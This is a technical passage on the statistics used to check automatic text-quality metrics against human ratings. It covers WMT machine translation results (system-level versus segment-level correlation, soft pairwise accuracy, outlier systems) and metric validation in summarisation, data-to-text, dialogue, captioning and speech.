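Graham and colleagues settled on 15 ratings per translation, which is sensible for scoring each translation accurately but inefficient for comparing metrics. With a reliability of 0.41, single ratings shrink the gap between two metrics' correlations to 64% of its true size, while averages of 15 keep 95%. But the same number of ratings, collected one per translation, covers 15 times as many translations, which cuts the standard error by a factor of nearly four. One rating each on many translations therefore separates metrics better, as long as more texts are available and the raters' strictness does not distort the comparison.

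When the test set is fixed, the main remedy is to collect more ratings, possibly many more. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary* (2024) concludes that, for many common evaluation metrics, even five to ten responses per item from each model and each team of raters are too few for reliable significance tests.

Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, count low statistical power among the weaknesses of summarisation benchmarks. They suggest a remedy that needs no new human ratings, from Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*. The 2022 study averaged each metric's scores over all 11,490 articles in a news test set instead of the 100 that people had rated. This narrowed the confidence intervals around the system-level correlations by 51% on SummEval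 and 16% on REALSumm. The human scores remained noisy, and two human rankings of the systems, each based on a random draw of 100 rated articles, agreed with a τ of only about 0.80 to 0.85. The remedy can't narrow the intervals around segment-level correlations, which can only use outputs that people have rated.

### Many comparisons at once

A test at the 0.05 level gives a false alarm in about one comparison in 20 when there is no real difference. The 45 entries in WMT's 2025 segment-level table form 990 pairs, so about 50 would look significant by chance if all the metrics were equally good. The number could be nearer 100 because Deutsch and colleagues define PERM-BOTH as a one-sided test. Applying it to metrics already sorted by score always tests in the direction of the observed gap, which doubles the false-alarm rate.

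The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Deutsch and colleagues applied it to the group of comparisons for each metric, and when they enlarged the groups, only a handful of results lost significance. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* uses Holm's procedure for the several hundred pairwise comparisons among its more than 30 metrics. Holm's procedure sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one exceeds its threshold. Like Bonferroni, it keeps the chance of even one false claim below 5%, but it detects at least as many real differences.

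WMT's 2025 description does not include a correction for multiple tests, and 1,000 swaps would be too few for one. With 990 tests, the smallest p-value would have to be at most 0.00005, which takes about 19,800 swaps if the real data count as one shuffle. The tests could also no longer stop at a p-value of 0.02.

*The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) notes that studies validating metrics use different data sets, correlation measures and significance tests. "Significantly better than BLEU" may therefore reflect different standards of evidence in different papers.

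### Averages over language pairs

WMT averages correlations over language pairs. Averaging 14 correlations with independent errors of similar size makes the standard error about 3.7 times smaller, so small gaps between metrics' averages can become significant. But a pair with few rated segments has a noisier correlation and still gets the same weight as the others.

A significant average can also hide disagreement between languages. Suppose metric A beats metric B by 0.03 in seven language pairs and loses by 0.02 in the other seven. A's average lead is 0.005, which will be significant in a permutation test with enough segments. That result holds for these 14 language pairs. For someone translating into a fifteenth language, the relevant sample is the 14 gaps, which have a standard deviation of 0.026. The standard error of their mean is 0.007, which is larger than the lead, so the data give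 no good reason to prefer A.

Graham and colleagues pooled 70 translations from each of nine language pairs into one list of 630 and ran one Williams's test for each pair of metrics. Only one of the six metrics was significantly outperformed by another. Pooling needs only one test per comparison, but it assumes that a given score from a metric indicates the same quality in every language. *XQ-MEval* tested this with translations of known quality and found that it is often false.

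## System-level correlation in machine translation and why it differs

System-level correlation compares a metric with human raters using one score per system instead of one per output. This matches the most common use of a metric, deciding which of two systems translates better. System-level and segment-level results can differ greatly. In WMT's 2025 evaluation, the language model GPT-4.1 agreed with the human raters more closely than any other metric at the system level, but it ranked 18th at the segment level.

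### From segment scores to a system score

A system's score is usually the average of its segment scores, x̄_i for the metric and z̄_i for the humans. The correlation coefficient is calculated from the N pairs (x̄_i, z̄_i), one per system.

BLEU and chrF, by contrast, are built from ratios of matching words or characters, and their usual system score adds up the matches over the whole test set before dividing. The example below simplifies BLEU to the share of an output's words that also occur in the reference.

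| System | Segment 1 (4 words) | Segment 2 (36 words) | Average of the two segments | All 40 words together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/4 = 0.500 | 27/36 = 0.750 | 0.625 | 29/40 = 0.725 |
| B | 3/4 = 0.750 | 24/36 = 0.667 | 0.708 | 27/40 = 0.675 |

System B has the higher average segment score, but system A scores higher when the words are counted together, because the long segment then has nine times the weight of the short one. A meta-evaluation that averages sentence-level BLEU scores therefore tests a slightly different metric from the one developers report.

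Up to 2016, WMT's raters ranked outputs, and a system's human score depended on how many of its comparisons it won. Under the later protocols, the score is an average of ratings or penalties.

### Averaging removes noise but not bias

Suppose each system has a true quality s_i, and that the human and metric scores for one output are both equal to s_i plus noise. If the two noise terms are independent and have the same variance, the expected Pearson correlation between averages over M segments is

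$$r_M = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 / M}$$

With a variance of 1 for the systems' quality and 9 for the noise in each score, the correlation depends on M as follows:

| Segments averaged | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.98 |

The metric is the same in every row. At 0.10 it looks almost useless, and at 0.98 almost perfect.

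Even a good system translates some sentences badly. If the metric does not detect which ones, those real differences in quality count as noise in the human scores, along with rater error. These differences average out over a test set, so a metric can rank systems well without being able to tell a system's good translations from its bad ones.

Real data show the same rise. When metrics were compared with expert ratings of English–German translations from WMT 2020, their average Kendall's τ was nearly three times as high for whole systems as for single outputs.

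Averaging does not remove an error that a metric repeats on every segment of a system's output. Suppose the metric also adds a constant bias to each system's scores, and these biases have a variance of 1 across systems. The correlation on single outputs hardly changes, falling from 0.10 to 0.095, but the correlation between 500-segment averages falls from 0.98 to 0.70. Even with unlimited segments, it would reach only 0.71.

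Two invented metrics show how much system-level and segment-level correlation can differ. Each output's human score is the system's quality (variance 1) plus a real difference specific to that translation (variance 9), with no rater error. The first metric's score is the system's quality plus unrelated noise (variance 9). The second metric's score is the full human score plus a little noise (variance 1) and a bias that differs between systems (variance 4).

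| Metric | r on single outputs | r on averages of 500 segments |
|---|---|---|
| Detects general quality only | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Detects every difference, but is biased | 0.82 | 0.45 |

A team should use the first metric to choose between systems and the second to find bad translations from one system.

Bias towards particular systems has several known sources. Developers may have tuned a system on the metric, which lowers the metric's agreement with people about that system. A metric may also use the same model as a system it scores. Lavie and colleagues point out that UvA-MT used the language model its team had entered in the 2025 translation task, so that model scored its own output.

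Scoring segments in batches can also make a prompted judge's errors repeat. To save money, Garland and Berger had their model score up to 20 segments from the same system in one batch. If half of a metric's noise were common to a whole batch, 500 segments would give only 25 independent draws of that half. In the first example above, the correlation over 500 segments would then be 0.91 instead of 0.98. Garland and Berger did not test for this effect, and a judge that sees several outputs together may also score them more consistently.

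Some language models are better at grading single translations than at grading whole systems. In *TQLite* (2026), a study of small models for grading translations, Gemini 2.0 Flash surpassed GPT-4 on single Chinese–English outputs from WMT 2022 but fell behind other models at system level. Both used the same prompt, which asks for a list of errors. A bias towards certain systems would produce this pattern, but chance could also explain it when there are few systems.

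### Few systems and outlier systems

A system-level correlation is uncertain because it is computed from so few systems. With 15 systems and an r of 0.80, the 95% Fisher interval runs from 0.49 to 0.93, and adding segments does not narrow it.

One very weak system can also determine the result. Suppose six systems have these average scores:

| System | Human average | Metric average |
|---|---|---|
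| A | 84 | 60 |
| B | 83 | 61 |
| C | 82 | 59 |
| D | 81 | 62 |
| E | 80 | 63 |
| F | 50 | 30 |

The metric mostly reverses the human raters' order of the first five systems, but both put F far behind the rest. The table below shows how the statistics change when F is included. The share of pairs in the right order is the fraction of system pairs that the metric orders as the human raters do.

| Statistic | A to E | A to F |
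|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | −0.70 | 0.98 |
| Spearman's ρ | −0.70 | 0.03 |
| Kendall's τ | −0.60 | −0.07 |
| Share of pairs in the right order | 0.20 | 0.47 |

An r of 0.98 here shows only that the metric correctly rates F as bad. Every statistic in the table improves when F is included, but Pearson's r changes far more than the others.

*Tangled up in BLEU* found that real evaluations had this problem, and that outlier systems often led researchers to false confidence in a metric. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn propose removing such systems with a rule based on medians, which a single extreme score cannot shift much:

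1. Find the median of the systems' human scores. In the example it is 81.5.
2. Find the distance of each system from that median, and take the median of those distances. Here it is 1.5.
3. Multiply that figure by 1.483, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed scores. The result is 2.2.
4. Remove every system that is more than 2.5 of these units from the median. F is 14 units away, and no other system is more than 1.2 away.

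WMT's 2020 results include correlations with and without outlier systems. Removing the outliers is reasonable if people will use the metric only to compare strong systems with one another. If they also need it to catch a broken system, the outliers are useful evidence, and they should look at both figures.

### Systems that are close together

Removing outliers still leaves pairs of systems that are easy to order, whereas researchers usually compare a new system with a slightly worse one. In their 2022 study of summarisation metrics, Deutsch, Dror and Roth therefore computed correlations using only pairs of systems whose metric scores differed by the small amounts common in practice. For ROUGE, their best estimate of the correlation with human judgments on such pairs was near 0.

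The earlier example with system bias shows why. If the biases have a variance of 1, the metric's error in the difference between two systems has a standard deviation of about 1.4, however many segments are averaged. The metric then orders two systems correctly 98% of the time if their true qualities differ by 3 points, but only 56% of the time if they differ by 0.2. A high correlation over all systems comes mainly from pairs that differ widely in quality.

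Noisy human ratings also contribute to the near-zero result. When two summarisers are almost equally good, a hundred rated articles may not be enough to show which is better, so even a perfect metric would often disagree with the human ranking. The study means that the usual system-level figures are not evidence that ROUGE works for close comparisons, but it does not show that ROUGE is useless for them.

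Lavie and colleagues estimated how large a metric's gap between two translation systems must be before people are likely to see a difference. For every pair of systems in the 2025 data, they tested whether the human scores differed significantly. They then fitted a non-decreasing curve that gives the probability of a significant human difference for each size of metric gap, and found the gap at which that probability reaches 80%. They did the same with a significance test on the metric's own scores. The last column is the gap from the metric's test divided by the gap from the human test.

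| Metric | Gap for a significant metric difference | Gap for a significant human difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.0013 | 0.0078 | 6.0 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.0046 | 0.048 | 10 |

A lead of 1 BLEU point is usually statistically significant, but people would probably see a significant difference only at a lead of 3 points. A gain of 0.5 points, which a popular rule treats as meaningful, is below both thresholds.

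The metric's own test resamples segments, so it shows whether a gap would hold up on other texts. It cannot show whether the metric is biased towards one of the systems, because that bias is the same in every resample. Noisy human ratings explain part of the distance between the two columns, but that noise is the same for every metric, so COMETKiwi's much higher ratio points to a weakness in COMETKiwi itself.

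These thresholds come from data pooled across 14 language pairs, and a metric's scale can differ between languages, so they are rough guides. Lavie and colleagues warn against using them in place of significance tests or human evaluation.

### Pairwise accuracy

In a 2021 paper, Kocmi and others proposed testing metrics on the decision that developers actually make, which is to pick the better of two systems. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of system pairs that the metric and the humans put in the same order:

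$$\text{PA} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<k} \mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\bar{x}_i - \bar{x}_k) = \operatorname{sign}(\bar{z}_i - \bar{z}_k)\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the signs agree and 0 if they do not. If no systems tie, Kendall's τ is 2·PA − 1, so a metric that scores systems at random has an expected pairwise accuracy of 0.5 and an expected τ of 0.

Pairwise accuracy weights all pairs equally, so a metric is penalized as much for reversing two systems that humans rate almost the same as for ranking a very poor system above an excellent one. The score is also coarse. Fifteen systems form 105 pairs, so only 106 values are possible, and many metrics get exactly the same score.

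### Soft pairwise accuracy

*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, by Thompson and colleagues, introduced *soft pairwise accuracy* (SPA) to fix both problems. SPA compares p-values instead of signs:

$$\text{SPA} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<k} \left(1 - \left|p^{h}_{ik} - p^{m}_{ik}\right|\right)$$

Here p^h_ik is a one-sided p-value for the claim that system i is better than system k, computed from the human scores, and p^m_ik is the same quantity computed from the metric's scores. Each p-value comes from repeatedly swapping the two systems' scores on randomly chosen segments and recomputing the difference between their averages, i's minus k's. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which this difference is at least as large as in the original scores. A value near 0 is strong evidence that i is better, a value near 1 is strong evidence that k is better,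 and 0.5 means no evidence either way.

Suppose the human ratings show that system A is clearly better than B and C, while B and C are almost equal.

| Claim | Human p-value | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| A is better than C | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| B is better than C | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| **Pairwise accuracy** | | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| **SPA** | | 0.96 | 0.77 |

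Metric 1 ranks C narrowly above B, which lowers its pairwise accuracy by a third but its SPA by only 0.03. Metric 2 ranks every pair correctly but gives only weak evidence that A is better than the others, which is clear from the human ratings. Rounding every p-value to 0 or 1 before applying the SPA formula gives pairwise accuracy.

For 2025, Lavie and colleagues computed both soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) and pairwise accuracy. The scores were very close, with GPT-4.1 at 0.849 under each, and the rankings were similar. SPA separated the metrics better, sorting the 45 entries into 20 rank clusters, compared with 10 for pairwise accuracy.

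One objection to SPA is that the WMT implementation averages segment scores, because computing a proper corpus-level BLEU score for each shuffle would make the resampling slow. Lavie and colleagues concede that this averaging is technically incorrect for BLEU, chrF and some of the submitted metrics. The effect seems small, because pairwise accuracy, which does not need this shortcut, gave BLEU 0.767 and chrF 0.783, compared with 0.770 and 0.789 under SPA.

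A more basic problem is that a metric scores higher on SPA when it is as uncertain as the human ratings, even if that uncertainty comes from noisy raters. Suppose system A is slightly better than B, but the ratings are so noisy that the human p-value is 0.30. A precise metric with a p-value of 0.01 in the right direction scores 0.71 on this pair, while a noisy metric with a p-value of 0.30 scores 1. This matters more as metrics become more precise than a single rater.

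SPA also depends on the size of the test set. As the number of segments grows, the p-values for any real difference approach 0 or 1, and SPA approaches pairwise accuracy. SPA scores from test sets of very different sizes are therefore not strictly comparable.

An SPA score also has to be compared with a baseline of about 0.5. The source sentinel, which ignores the translations and so gives every system the same scores, had an SPA of 0.509 in 2025. UvA-MT did worse, at 0.466. If the human ratings don't clearly separate many pairs of systems, a metric that never separates any pair scores well above 0.5.

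Finally, SPA depends on which systems are in the sample. The balance between adequacy and fluency, which Shayegh and Kazemi adjusted by reweighting systems, also changes how SPA ranks metrics.

### WMT's official statistics since 2008

WMT has changed its statistics at both levels several times, often together with its human protocol. The table lists the main ones.

| Years | Human judgments | System level | Segment level |
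|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | rankings of outputs | Spearman's ρ | from 2010, versions of Kendall's τ |
| 2014–2016 | mainly rankings | Pearson's r | Kendall's τ |
| 2017–2020 | direct assessment | Pearson's r | Kendall's τ on pairs more than 25 points apart; in 2017 also Pearson's r |
| 2021–2023 | expert MQM | pairwise accuracy, among others | τ-b in 2021 and 2022; Pearson's r, among others, in 2023 |
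| 2024 | expert MQM | SPA | acc\*eq |
| 2025 | ESA for 14 pairs, MQM for 2 | SPA | acc\*eq |
| 2026 | contrastive ESA | SPA | screen-based PDP |

Spearman fully penalizes a metric for reversing two nearly equal systems. The move to Pearson in 2014 reduced that penalty but made the results sensitive to outliers. Pairwise accuracy limits this problem by considering only the order of systems. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) also considers order, but gives less weight to pairs that the human ratings do not clearly separate.

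At segment level, most of the main statistics before 2026 counted ordered pairs, but the organisers also used Pearson's r in some years, including 2017 and 2023. The 2026 statistic, PDP, is also linear. SPA can detect the bias towards particular systems that PDP barely penalises, but it doesn't measure how well a metric scores individual outputs.

These changes make it hard to compare a metric's scores across years. A rise in its official score may come from a new statistic, a new protocol or a new set of languages. It is safer to compare metrics within one year, or to recompute an old year's results with the new statistic.

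### Results in 2024 and 2025

In 2024, metrics trained on human ratings did well at both the system and segment levels. Freitag and colleagues report that these metrics still worked on translations by large language models, which some researchers had doubted. MetaMetrics-MT, which combines the scores of several other metrics, ranked first when results were averaged over both levels and three language pairs.

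In 2025, different kinds of metric did best at the segment and system levels. These are some of Lavie and colleagues' results, averaged over the 14 language pairs with references. TASER-Ref prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with the reference, and GEMBA-v2 prompts GPT-4.1 mini without one.

| Metric | System level: SPA (rank) | Segment level: acc\*eq (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 (1) | 0.489 (18) |
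| TASER-Ref | 0.846 (1) | 0.549 (5) |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 (2) | 0.352 (31) |
| GEMBA-v2 | 0.811 (3) | 0.533 (9) |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 (4) | 0.558 (1) |
| chrF | 0.789 (4) | 0.554 (2) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.730 (7) | 0.176 (38) |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 (9) | 0.539 (8) |
| Source sentinel | 0.509 (19) | 0.193 (37) |

The two columns use different statistics, so GPT-4.1's 0.849 at system level and 0.489 at segment level don't show that it judges systems better than outputs. Only the ranks can be compared, and these are ranks of significance clusters, so several metrics can share one. Ordered by score alone, GPT-4.1 is 21st of 45 at segment level and YiSi-1 is eighth at system level.

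Across all 45 entries, the Spearman correlation between the two columns is only about 0.28. It is 0.74 among the 12 general-purpose language models that the organisers prompted themselves, and 0.55 among the other 33 entries. Within each group, then, the entries that judge systems best also tend to judge outputs best, but the prompted models as a group rank much lower at segment level than at system level.

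Their coarse grades are a likely cause. Suppose a judge only gives scores of 80 or 90, and gives 90 to 55% of system A's outputs and 50% of system B's, with each score independent of the others. On a single segment, it scores A higher 27.5% of the time, scores B higher 22.5% of the time, and ties them the other 50%. Over 500 segments, A's average will be higher about 94% of the time. Ties lower the judge's acc\*eq if the human raters seldom tie the same outputs, but they hardly affect the averages.

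The 2025 data allow a rough check of this explanation. Lavie and colleagues report separate results for English–Italian and English–Maasai, the two language pairs without references. The source sentinel's acc\*eq equals the share of output pairs that human raters tied, and that share was much higher for these two language pairs than for the other 14.

| Metric | Segment-level acc\*eq, 14 pairs with references | Two pairs without references |
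|---|---|---|
| Source sentinel (human tie share) | 0.193 | 0.333 |
| Claude 4 | 0.352 | 0.419 |
| Command A | 0.382 | 0.443 |
| Command R7B | 0.248 | 0.373 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.176 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.489 | 0.496 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.484 | 0.485 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.530 | 0.514 |

Where human ties were more common, most of the prompted models gained between 0.06 and 0.13, while the trained metrics with continuous scores stayed about the same. We would expect this if ties were lowering the prompted models' results. However, the comparison covers only two language pairs, and they also differ from the others in ways besides ties.

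Llama 4 Maverick's 0.176 is odd, because calibration should let any metric reach at least 0.193, the share of pairs that humans rated as ties, by calling every pair a tie. Missing scores, or a threshold chosen from a sample of the pairs, could explain it.

GPT-4.1 gained almost nothing, so ties probably don't explain its 18th place. It ranked second at system level and fourth at segment level in the two language pairs without references, where reference-based metrics could not compete. In the other 14 pairs, about half of the entries ahead of it were reference-based. Its low rank therefore has a lot to do with how well reference-based metrics did on single outputs that year. The organisers used chrF to choose which segments people rated, which may have helped some of these metrics. TASER-Ref, a language model that reads the reference, was near the top at both levels.

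### Results in 2026

The organisers presented their 2026 results in October. *WMT26*, a listing of the conference programme, credits the findings paper, subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", to Lavie, Hanneman, Perrella and 15 others. *Hy-MT3* reprints ten rows of the findings paper's main table, and the ranks below are relative to those ten rows only.

| Metric | System level: SPA (rank) | Segment level: PDP (rank) |
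|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.924 (1) | 0.736 (1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.920 (2) | 0.735 (2) |
| bytepop_pro10 | 0.918 (3) | 0.733 (3) |
| chrF | 0.890 (4) | 0.601 (5) |
| spBLEU | 0.885 (5) | 0.566 (6) |
| gemba-poly | 0.884 (6) | 0.510 (8) |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 (7) | 0.610 (4) |
| BERTScore | 0.858 (8) | 0.496 (9) |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.822 (9) | 0.540 (7) |
| COMETKiwi | 0.724 (10) | 0.426 (10) |

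In these rows, unlike in 2025, the same three entries lead at both the segment and system levels. The Spearman correlation between the two columns is 0.88. BERTScore, which ranked third at the segment level in 2025, is ninth of ten.

The ten rows include the leaders and some familiar baselines, so they are not a random sample of the entries, and this selection makes the two levels look more alike. WMT had planned to run YiSi-1, the segment-level winner of 2025, as a baseline, but it is not among the ten. The rows therefore can't show whether it fell behind the language models, as chrF did.

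*Hy-MT3* concludes that all the evaluators based on language models clearly outperformed conventional metrics, but the table contradicts this. Gemba-poly, which runs on Llama 3.3 70B, averages 0.697 over the two levels, below chrF (0.746), COMET-22 (0.736) and spBLEU (0.725). The choice of language model seems to matter more than whether the evaluator uses one.

The new segment-level statistic may account for part of the change, since PDP penalises a judge with coarse grades only a little for tying two outputs that differ slightly. But the models were also newer, and the human protocol, the references and the languages had changed. The results cover the eight language pairs that WMT26 (2026) asked participants to prioritise, four of which were new that year. Recomputing the 2025 segment-level results with PDP would isolate the effect of the statistic, and the organisers have published the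 scores needed.

System-level agreement also rose for metrics that had not changed. From 2025 to 2026, SPA rose from 0.789 to 0.890 for chrF, from 0.709 to 0.862 for COMET-22 and from 0.526 to 0.724 for COMETKiwi. COMETKiwi does not use the reference, so the new kind of reference cannot explain its gain. One possible reason is that WMT had planned to have people rate every system in 2026, and weak systems add pairs that are easy to order.

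Gemini 3.6 Flash is ahead of chrF by 0.034 at system level and by 0.135 at segment level. These gaps are on different scales, and small gaps mean more at system level because the scores there are close to their maximum of 1. At system level, chrF's score is 0.110 below 1 and Gemini's is 0.076 below, so by this measure chrF's disagreement with the human raters is about 45% larger.

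## Segment-level correlation in summarisation, dialogue, captioning and speech

Researchers who test metrics for summaries, dialogue, captions or speech use the same statistics as translation researchers, but most of these fields have no yearly contest that sets a standard method. Their data sets often cover only a few systems, and their raters often score several aspects of quality separately. According to *The illusion of a perfect metric*, developers first validated BLEU and ROUGE on system averages, BERTScore on both system averages and single outputs, and Prometheus, a language model trained to grade text, only on single outputs.

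In summarisation, the segment is the article. Researchers call the within-segment correlation *summary-level*, *sample-level* or *input-level*, and the pooled correlation *dataset-level*.

### SummEval

Much of this work relies on ratings that Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected for 100 random news articles and the summaries that 16 models wrote of them. Five crowd workers and three experts scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four aspects:

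- Coherence: the sentences fit together.
- Consistency: the facts match the article.
- Fluency: each sentence is well written.
- Relevance: the summary picks out the important content.

The average scores of the experts and the crowd workers had a Pearson correlation close to 0. At first the experts agreed with one another slightly less than the crowd workers did (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.41 for the experts and 0.49 for the crowd workers). The experts then rechecked the summaries on which they differed most, while seeing each other's scores, and their alpha rose to 0.71. Three new experts working separately would probably agree less than 0.71 suggests. Later studies generally use the expert scores.

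Fabbri and colleagues count 16 models, but their table of human ratings also includes a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article. *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* (2021) therefore counts 17 systems and 1,700 summaries.

The original study reports only system-level Kendall's τ correlations. Its values for coherence, consistency and relevance are multiples of 1/136. Since 17 systems form 136 pairs, the calculation evidently included the baseline. With 17 systems, τ must be about 0.35 or higher to differ significantly from zero. On coherence, chrF (0.40) was the only quality metric that reached this threshold.

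### Language-model judges and the choice of grouping

G-Eval, a 2023 method, has GPT-4 reason through the evaluation before it gives a grade. Its results on SummEval, like those of many later judges, are correlations computed within each article. *Check-Eval* (2024) has a language model check a summary against a list of criteria. Measured the same way, its Spearman correlation on consistency is 0.605, against 0.507 for G-Eval, and its Kendall correlation is 0.570, against 0.425.

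Check-Eval's lead is 0.10 under one coefficient and 0.15 under the other. Its two coefficients are also unusually close, which tends to happen when scores take few distinct values and many are tied. If the metric and the human raters both used only two grades, Spearman's ρ and τ-b would be identical. Ties may therefore account for part of the wider lead. Researchers have not settled on a single coefficient. *AllSummedUp* (2025), a French comparison of summarisation metrics, notes that the SummEval study used Kendall, QuestEval used Pearson, and G-Eval and UniEval used Spearman.

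The grouping makes a larger difference. Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT*, computed Spearman correlations on SummEval at three levels. These are some of their results for consistency:

| Metric | Within article | Pooled | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.153 | 0.137 | 0.744 |
| BARTScore | 0.367 | 0.334 | 0.435 |
| ChatGPT, short prompt | 0.435 | 0.425 | 0.833 |
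| ChatGPT, told to act as a human annotator | 0.414 | 0.376 | 0.007 |
| ChatGPT, with definitions and step-by-step instructions | 0.338 | 0.302 | −0.149 |

BARTScore is the probability that a summarisation model assigns to a summary given the article. Within articles, its correlation with human ratings is more than twice that of ROUGE-1, but at system level ROUGE-1 correlates much better. Pooling summaries across articles changes the correlations little, unlike in the translation data, perhaps because these news articles are about equally hard to summarise.

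The last three rows come from one model. Telling ChatGPT to act as a human annotator lowered its within-article correlation by 0.02 and its system-level correlation by 0.83. The expert scores help explain the large system-level drop. Twelve of the 17 entries have average consistency scores between 4.82 and 4.99, where a gap of 0.01 is a difference of three grade points in total over 300 ratings. Spearman's ρ depends on the order of these systems, however small the gaps between them. The wide resampling intervals for SummEval's system-level correlations reflect the same lack of information about how the systems differ.

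Gao and colleagues' ChatGPT study also compared each expert with the average of all three. On consistency, the experts' within-article correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.84, well above ChatGPT's. But the average includes each expert's own scores, which biases the comparison in the experts' favour. If three raters gave uncorrelated scores with equal spread, each would still correlate with the average at 1/√3, or about 0.58.

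*Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) uses within-system correlation instead. GPT-4's Spearman correlation with the SummEval experts on coherence was 0.43 for one system and 0.29 for another. For a third system, GPT-4 gave all 100 summaries a 5 for consistency, so the correlation was undefined. The experts gave that system an average of 4.96, so GPT-4's grades were almost entirely right, although the paper presents them as an extreme case of generous grading.

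The result can reverse again when summaries are rated differently. In the REALSumm data, raters list the facts in a reference summary and count how many of them appear in the system's summary. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) reports a within-article Spearman correlation of 0.195 for ChatGPT on these data, even with the reference in the prompt, against 0.498 for ROUGE-1. This kind of rating suits ROUGE-1 because ROUGE-1 counts words shared with a reference.

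Most of the benchmarks consist of news. Dai and colleagues cite a 2024 study of metrics that check facts by answering questions or by testing whether the article implies the summary. These metrics had Spearman correlations with human ratings of 0.45 to 0.59 on news and −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical text.

Recent papers still mix different statistics. Lai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *DIFFSCORE*, score a text by how well a language model can restore hidden words. Their summarisation table gives segment-level Spearman for SummEval and another news set, system-level Pearson for REALSumm, Pearson for two sets of factuality ratings, and pairwise accuracy for a sixth set. They average all twelve columns, which gives 0.544 for their fine-tuned metric and 0.519 for BARTScore. The columns are on different scales, so this lead of 0.025 is hard to interpret.

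It also looks wrong that BLEU has a correlation of 0.733 with informativeness on the second news set in that table while ROUGE-1 has 0.114, since both count words shared with a reference. The two figures may come from different groupings or different reference texts.

### Data-to-text: nine systems or 2,007 texts

*Human vs Automatic Metrics* (Shimorina, 2018) compared the two levels on WebNLG, a task in which systems turn one to five database facts into text. Nine systems each generated texts for 223 inputs. Crowd workers rated every text from 1 to 3 for semantic adequacy, grammaticality and fluency, with three ratings per text. The metrics were BLEU, METEOR and TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference.

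Of the nine correlations between a metric and a human rating, only the one between METEOR and semantic adequacy was significant at system level. All nine were significant at sentence level, where that one was the highest (ρ = 0.73) and the other eight ranged from 0.49 to 0.59.

The number of data points explains most of this contrast. With nine systems, Spearman's ρ must reach 0.70 to be significant at the 5% level, and more after a correction for multiple tests. With 2,007 texts, 0.04 is enough. The texts are not independent, but even with 223 independent texts the threshold would be only 0.13. A correlation of 0.59 would therefore be significant across the texts but not across nine systems, so the lack of significance at system level is not evidence that the metrics rank systems badly.

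The sentence-level figures appear to be pooled over all inputs, so differences between short and long inputs may have inflated them.

Shimorina recommends sentence-level correlation because it is more useful for error analysis, and observes that researchers with only a few systems tend to use it anyway.

### Dialogue, stories and image captions

Dialogue and story data sets have even fewer systems. The version of the USR dialogue data that Gao and colleagues prepared for their 2024 comparison of correlation measures has two sets of 60 conversations, with replies from five systems rated on six aspects. The story data set HANNA has 60 prompts, with stories from six systems rated on six aspects.

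With five systems to rank, a system-level rank correlation on USR can be significant at the 5% level only if it is perfect. Five systems can be ranked in 120 ways, so a metric that ranks them exactly as the humans do has a two-sided p-value of 2/120, or 0.017. If the metric swaps two neighbours, the p-value rises to 0.083.

Within a conversation, τ is just as coarse, since five replies form only ten pairs, but the coefficients from 60 conversations can be averaged. For a metric with no relation to the ratings, the standard error of that average is about 0.05, so the average could reach 0.1 by chance. Each metric also has twelve results, one for each aspect of each set, and the best of twelve noisy results will make the metric look better than it is.

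Image captioning researchers often test metrics on data with no competing systems, such as Flickr8k-Expert. Experts graded its image–caption pairs from 1 (unrelated to the image) to 4 (no errors). People wrote the captions, many of them for a different image. Researchers compute a single Kendall's τ over all the pairs, so the correlation is pooled.

With only four grades, many human scores tie, so the highest τ a metric can reach depends on which version of τ is used. The table gives this maximum for a metric that never ties two captions and orders them correctly whenever their human scores differ.

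| Share of captions with grades 1, 2, 3 and 4 | τ_a | τ_b | τ_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 70%, 15%, 10%, 5% | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

Kendall's τ_c, common in captioning, corrects for the small number of grades but not for an uneven spread of ratings among them. Its maximum possible value therefore varies between data sets, and a τ_c of 0.5 could be half of the maximum on one and four fifths of it on another.

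Many of the pairs also compare a caption of the image with a caption of a different image. A metric can do well on these pairs by recognising the main objects, so its τ is weak evidence of whether it could choose between two accurate captions.

### Speech

Speech researchers train programs to predict a recording's *mean opinion score*, which is the average of listeners' ratings from 1 to 5. They usually report two correlations between predicted and actual scores, one over all recordings (utterance level) and one over each speech synthesiser's average scores (system level). The utterance-level correlation is normally pooled because different synthesisers often read different sentences.

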